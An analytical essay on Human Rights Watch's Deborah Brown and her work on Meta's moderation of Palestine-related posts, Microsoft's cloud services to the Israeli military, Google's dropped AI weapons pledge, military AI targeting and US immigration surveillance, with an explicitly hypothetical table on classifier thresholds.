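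The third was government requests. Israel's Cyber Unit, part of the State Attorney's Office, asks platforms to remove posts for breaking the platforms' own rules, without a court order. Media outlets reported 9,500 requests between 7 October and mid-November 2023, almost 60 percent of them to Meta, and an Israeli official said platforms complied with 94 percent. A high compliance rate might mean that Meta defers to Israel, or that the unit mostly reports posts that do break the rules. It isn't possible to tell which from the 1,050 cases, because Meta doesn't tell users when a government has asked for a removal. Brown and Younes wrote only of "apparent deference".

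### How automated moderation makes errors

The fourth cause was automation. Meta says its software finds over 90 percent of the content the company judges to break its rules before any user reports it. In the spring of 2021, the figure was 99.7 percent for content under the Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy. These percentages don't measure how many removals were mistakes, and Meta does not publish its software's error rates. Software also ranks automatic removals for human review and helps to process appeals.

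Brown and Younes argued that software is poor at judging context, and many of their examples look like mistakes that a person would have caught. Three users reported that Instagram had removed the same image of a dead man holding a dead girl, both fully clothed, under its rule on nudity and sexual activity. Instagram warned another user that a comment containing only Palestinian flags might hurt others. Its translation tool also inserted "Palestinian terrorists" into some profiles that contained the word "Palestinian", a flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God". Meta apologised for the translation error.

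Meta also made its software more aggressive that month. A *classifier*, a program that sorts posts into categories, scores each post on how likely it is to break a rule, and Meta acts on posts that score above a threshold. On 13 October 2023 Meta announced that it had lowered the threshold for no longer recommending borderline posts. The Oversight Board then disclosed that Meta had also lowered the thresholds for automatically removing posts from Israel and Gaza, in any language, under its rules on hate speech, incitement and bullying. The Board's companion decision, available in the CYRILLA database of digital rights law, adds graphic content to that list. The Board said the change made Meta less likely to miss harmful posts but more likely to remove harmless ones. Meta had not reversed the change by 11 December.

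*Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a Wall Street Journal story based partly on internal documents, revealed that Meta had tightened its filters for Instagram comments across the region and then tightened them further in the Palestinian territories alone. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* gives the leaked figures. Meta first lowered the filtering threshold from 80 percent to 40, and then to 25 percent for Palestinians. A Meta spokesperson said this was because more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules.

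To see what such a change does, suppose people post 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 break the rules and 9,000 are harmless, and the classifier's scores are accurate on average.

| Threshold | Harmful comments hidden | Harmless comments hidden | Share of hidden comments that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 600 | 60 | 9% |
| 40% | 840 | 220 | 21% |
| 25% | 930 | 430 | 32% |

The last step hides 90 more harmful comments and 210 more harmless ones. A split roughly like this is unavoidable, because a score of 30 percent means the classifier estimates that a comment is more likely to be harmless than harmful. Meta might reasonably accept that in an emergency, since missing a call for violence can do more damage than wrongly hiding a harmless comment. But outsiders can't judge the tradeoff without the real figures for this table. The lower threshold for Palestinians is also more direct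 evidence of unequal treatment than anything in the 1,050 cases, because it means Meta could hide a harmless comment from Ramallah and leave up one with the same score from Tel Aviv.

However, the lower removal thresholds probably explain few of those cases. Those thresholds applied to posts from Israel and Gaza, while Brown and Younes mostly received English posts from around the world. The rule Meta cited most often in their cases was its spam rule, which the Board did not list. Meta even relaxed some of its automatic spam limits during the war.

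In hundreds of cases Meta removed comments such as "Free Palestine", "Ceasefire Now" and "From the river to the sea" as spam. One guess is that spam filters look for repetition, and many people were posting the same few words. This fits with how Meta treated "From the river to the sea" elsewhere. A later Oversight Board decision concerned three Facebook posts containing the slogan, all of which Meta had left up. Users had appealed to have the posts removed, but one of Meta's automated tools closed their appeals without human review.

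### What the cases can and cannot show

We can't measure how common wrongful removal is from cases that people send in. UPI (2023) reported that Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of content in the three days after the attack. According to JURIST's *Meta announces measures to curb disinformation and violence amid renewed Israel-Hamas conflict* (2023), these were in Hebrew and Arabic. Human Rights Watch received only 27 cases in any language other than English. Its collection barely overlaps with Meta's total, so we can't find the error rate by dividing one number by the other.

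The cases also cannot show that one side suffered more, despite the ratio of 1,049 to one. Human Rights Watch had accused Israel of apartheid, so supporters of Israel may have been less inclined to write to it. The Hebrew request did not appear on Instagram, where much of the censorship took place. Under the rule for unclear cases, at least as Brown and Younes worded it, they kept a post only if they could confirm that it was peaceful support for Palestinians. In the Oversight Board's hostage case, Meta's software also removed a pro-Israel post, which showed a woman begging her kidnappers for her life and carried the hashtag #FreeIsrael.

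Brown and Younes acknowledged much of this. They wrote that the distribution of their cases "does not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship" and that their findings applied only to trends within those cases. They also acknowledged that Meta allows a good deal of pro-Palestinian expression and criticism of Israel. These caveats are hard to reconcile with the report's description of the censorship as "systemic and global", unless "global" only means that the cases came from many countries.

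The cases show that particular errors happened, and that several happened repeatedly to unconnected people. A single removal of a clothed body as nudity might be one moderator's mistake, but a fault in the system is more likely when three people report the removal of the same image. Most of the users also said that Meta had never restricted them before, though they had joined years earlier. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should help to remedy harm it causes, so the broken appeals matter even if such errors are rare, because a user who can't appeal has no remedy.

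To measure bias, someone would need data that only Meta can supply. They would have to draw a random sample of Meta's removals, have people who know the languages check them, and compare the error rates for each side. Brown and Younes asked for parts of this, including the classifiers' error rates and an audit of how fairly Meta applies its exception for newsworthy posts.

### Meta's reply and what it has changed

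Meta answered on 6 December 2023 in a letter from Miranda Sissons, its director of human rights policy. She said human rights principles had guided its crisis measures. She acknowledged that temporary measures could have unintended effects, "like inadvertently limiting harmless or even helpful content", and that Meta could not always review everything during a conflict. Users outside the EU had no way to appeal when Meta demoted their posts. The letter supports Brown's account of how the errors happened, but Meta did not concede how many there were.

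When Human Rights Watch released the report, Brown accused Meta of "tired apologies and empty promises" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). That was somewhat unfair, because Meta had done some of what it promised. *Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter* (Sissons, 2024) lists a new classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew and better recognition of Arabic dialects, both of which followed from BSR's review. Meta was also removing the most graphic posts without giving strikes, so that people trying to raise awareness of the war would not lose their accounts.

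Brown's complaint about government requests holds up better. Sissons wrote that Meta does not remove content simply because a government asks. But Meta still had no figures on how often it removes posts under its own rules after such a request, and Sissons called collecting them "a complex, long-term project", the same words Meta had used a year earlier. That October, a group of civil society organisations wrote to Meta that its response to BSR's recommendations was insufficient (the letter is reproduced in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine*, 2024). Meta published what it called its final update on the recommendations in December 2025 (Meta, 2025).

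On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end fact-checking in the United States and drop some restrictions on speech about immigration and gender. Its software would look only for illegal content and serious violations, and Meta would wait for users to report less serious ones. OpenGlobalRights noted that Meta would also raise the threshold for removing posts, which it had lowered in October 2023.

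In Swissinfo's *How Meta's fact-checking shift threatens human rights* (2025), Brown called the change an "extremely imprudent decision". She was worried that misinformation can incite violence and even genocide, and that Meta had no detailed plan for managing the risks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) welcomed part of the change, with reservations, because it thought Meta had suppressed valuable political speech for years.

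Her two positions are compatible. In 2023 she and Younes had also noted abuse that stayed up, such as the comment "Make Gaza a parking lot", which Instagram reviewed and allowed. A higher threshold leaves up more abuse of this kind. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 25 percent back to 80 would leave up 370 more harmless comments and 330 more harmful ones. Reducing both kinds of error requires better classifiers or more human reviewers, and Brown and Younes had asked that people have a role in the final decisions.

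The new approach also does little about the rule they criticised most. Meta's software still looks for terrorism, among other serious violations, so it can still automatically remove posts that mention Hamas.

Users in the EU can now also complain to Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body created under the Digital Services Act. It received more than 24,000 complaints about platforms between April 2025 and March 2026, Courthouse News reported. The centre found that Meta and others had repeatedly deleted legitimate posts and left up hateful ones. Its reviewers are independent of the platforms, but they too see only the cases that users bring.

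## How did AI come into her work, and what has she said about it?

Brown came to AI through subjects she already covered, such as the software that moderates posts for Meta. She is not an AI specialist, and as of August 2026 her Human Rights Watch profile did not list AI among her areas of focus. As deputy director, she also speaks for a division that works on AI and has had its own AI specialists. One was Anna Bacciarelli, a programme manager who, according to her Human Rights Watch profile, had earlier started Amnesty International's work on AI.

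Brown has made few statements of her own about AI. Apart from what she and Younes wrote about Meta's software in 2023, the clearest are two quotations about Microsoft from October 2025 and part of a commentary she co-signed in early 2026. The organisation's other publications on AI give its position, which may differ from hers in some details. She has made no known public statement on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or on the risk of human extinction from AI.

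Her statements on AI fit Human Rights Watch's usual approach. The organization looks at what a system is already doing to particular people, asks which of their existing rights are at stake, and calls for binding law because companies can withdraw their promises. It does not object to AI as such, and its *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) is about its own use of AI in an investigation.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

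In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The archive reportedly held millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Sources in the unit said Israeli authorities had used it alongside AI targeting tools to find bombing targets in Gaza. The authorities had also reportedly used it to blackmail and detain people in the West Bank.

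The Associated Press had reported that February that the military also used Microsoft's Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then cross-checked the results with its own AI targeting systems. If the report is right, a mistranslated phone call could affect whom the military attacked.

In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It opened a second review after the August reports. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's story and had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

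The next day Human Rights Watch and five other groups wrote to the company. They published the letter on 10 October, and Brown commented on it in Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025). She called Microsoft's decision "an important first step" and asked the company to review all its business with Israeli authorities. She said it should make sure that its products "are not complicit in Israel’s extermination of Palestinians and other serious abuses". Human Rights Watch had already accused Israel of extermination, a crime against humanity, and of acts of genocide. Israel rejects those accusations.

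In the letter, Access Now's *Microsoft must come clean on its role in Israel’s war on Gaza*, the groups rely on the UN Guiding Principles, which they interpret as requiring companies to check more carefully for abuses when doing business in a war. They wanted Microsoft to suspend any business with Israeli authorities where there was evidence that it contributed to grave abuses. They also asked the company to publish its findings in full and explain how it would compensate Palestinians it had helped to harm.

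Microsoft's main defence, given by a spokesperson quoted in JURIST's *Human rights groups tell Microsoft to suspend business with Israel government*, was that it had never been aware that its customer was using its services to surveil civilians. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, explained that Microsoft does not open customers' files in this kind of investigation because it has promised them privacy. The reviewers looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails. Smith thanked the Guardian for reporting information that Microsoft could not access itself.

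This makes the May statement much less reassuring, since a company that can't see a customer's files will struggle to find evidence of what the customer does with them. But privacy advocates can hardly ask Microsoft to read everyone's files. The groups argued that Unit 8200's history of surveillance made the risk foreseeable, so Microsoft should have acted without needing to see the files. I think that is mostly right, because the evidence that finally led Microsoft to act included records of how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, which Microsoft could have checked earlier without opening any files.

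Five of the six groups wrote to Microsoft again on 7 May 2026, according to EFF. In Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, they complained that Microsoft had neither released its findings nor answered the earlier questions. Human Rights Watch did not sign this letter.

Microsoft then announced tighter human rights controls, which Davies and Abraham (2026) reported on 4 June in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised to improve how it vets national security contracts before signing them. It had also given employees a way to report concerns anonymously. It still sells the ministry cloud and AI services, including translation. It did not list the services it had disabled or mention compensation, so the groups got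 only part of what they had asked for.

Microsoft also noted press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. If the ministry did, the people whose calls are in the archive are probably no better off, and pressure on one company can't do much about that.

### Google and the limits of a pledge

Microsoft could enforce its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, whereas Google had dropped a comparable rule in February 2025.

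The rule dated from 2018, when Google faced an outcry over its work on Project Maven, a US military AI programme. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) reports that Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Google removed that promise on 4 February 2025. Its new principles commit the company to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google changes policies to allow AI for weapons and surveillance* (2025).

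Human Rights Watch published *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) two days later. Brown reposted the article, which suggests that she thought it worth reading, but not necessarily that she agreed with it. Human Rights Watch worried that armed forces relying on faulty data or calculations might attack the wrong people and kill civilians. It also thought AI made it harder to hold anyone accountable for such attacks. Its main conclusion was that "voluntary guidelines are not a substitute for regulation and enforceable law".

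Google's executives cited a global competition for AI leadership and said that values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights should guide AI development. Google still says it will align its products with human rights, but Human Rights Watch objected that the company did not explain how. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

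Google's old pledge had some value because employees could cite it when they objected to a project, though Human Rights Watch conceded that it was unclear how far the company had followed it. But a pledge binds only the company that makes it, and only for as long as the company likes. Project Maven continued without Google, and the software company Palantir now supplies its main system.

### AI in military targeting

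US forces reportedly used that system, Maven Smart System, in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They combined it with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Human Rights Watch cited the campaign in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva that June. The briefing sets out the organisation's position rather than Brown's.

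Human Rights Watch asked states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they had agreed on rules and safeguards. It also asked them to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force. The briefing is about systems that advise people, and Human Rights Watch has separately called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

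Human Rights Watch based its argument on the existing laws of war. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. To make either judgment, they have to know roughly how their weapons and methods will behave. The organization argued that armed forces are adopting AI before anyone has tested it well enough to know this. Simulations and trials reveal only some of the ways a system can fail, and when engineers can't explain an output, they may not be able to find the source of an error.

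Human Rights Watch was also concerned about speed. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, British forces tested a prototype called Project ASGARD, which its backers said cut the time needed to find and attack a target from hours or days to minutes. The law requires only "feasible" precautions, so a commander with a few minutes might claim that there was no time to check for civilians. Human Rights Watch argued that armed forces cannot create the time pressure and then use it as an excuse. This seems to me the strongest argument in the briefing, because it holds even if the AI is accurate.

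The argument about human judgment is more open to dispute. People tend to defer to a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong (*automation bias*), and an officer may be unable to see that the underlying data is poor. Human Rights Watch had earlier found that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But officers without AI also make mistakes with bad intelligence, so a fair test would compare decisions made with and without it.

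Many governments regard military AI as a strategic necessity, and senior US officials gave it much of the credit for the pace and scale of the Iran campaign. That shows AI can help an army strike more targets, but not that it helps strike the right ones. Only independent testing could settle whether AI leads to more or fewer civilian deaths. The lack of such testing is a reason for a pause, but less clearly for a permanent ban.

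### AI policy and immigration enforcement in the United States

Brown and her colleague Brian Root wrote about AI policy in *Why Transferring TikTok to US Control Misses the Point*, a JURIST commentary that Human Rights Watch also posted in February 2026. A deal finalised on 22 January had moved TikTok's American business from its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to a group of mostly US investors. Brown and Root argued that the deal concentrated control over information in fewer hands while the Trump administration was pressuring technology companies and loosening the rules for them.

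AI was Brown and Root's main example of the loosening of regulation. Technology companies spent over $320,000 a day on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, and much of the largest companies' contact with the government was about AI policy. That year the administration issued three executive orders on AI and an "AI Action Plan", which the companies praised and civil society groups criticised as an opening to further deregulation. Another order was meant to block state and local AI rules. The administration has argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold American companies back. Brown and Root did not answer that argument or say which AI rules they wanted.

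Brown and Root were more specific about personal data. The administration said the deal kept Americans' data away from a foreign adversary and called Oracle, which holds 15 percent of the new company, "trusted, secure". They replied that Oracle had paid $115 million in 2024 to settle a lawsuit alleging that it collected and sold people's data without consent. They wanted legal protection for personal data no matter who owns the app, which is consistent with what Brown had written about DOGE.

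*Technology Expands ICE's Capacity for Abuse*, an August 2026 Human Rights Watch article on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), covers the same gap in the law. This too is the organisation's position. The article followed an unofficial congressional hearing in July, where witnesses described how the government was linking its data systems. The office of Rep. Ramirez, one of the two hosts, said the witnesses had also discussed AI in immigration enforcement.

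One of the tools is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents scan a person's face with a smartphone and search for it in several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that agents used it in Minnesota during a large operation in early 2026. Human Rights Watch had documented agents there driving to the homes of people who had observed their operations. It feared that such surveillance would violate privacy, lead to racial profiling and scare people away from protests.

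Those visits resemble the harms Brown had predicted from merged government records, but agents might have found the addresses another way, for instance from licence plates.

The government argues that these tools help it enforce the law. A House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing in 2025 titled *Leveraging Technology to Strengthen Immigration Enforcement*. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to ICE, says its product only helps investigators after the fact and uses publicly available images.

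But the permitted uses can grow. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security reported that ICE used Clearview only to investigate child sexual exploitation. That September, ICE signed a new $3.75 million contract that also covered assaults on officers, according to Reader Supported News' *The Powerful Tools in ICE's Arsenal to Track Suspects — and Protesters*. Both are serious crimes, and the second use may well be justified, but an agency that can widen its own limits in a contract is much like a company that can rewrite its own principles. Human Rights Watch asked Congress to require federal agencies to follow human rights law when they use surveillance technology, and to pass a strong data protection law covering both agencies and companies.
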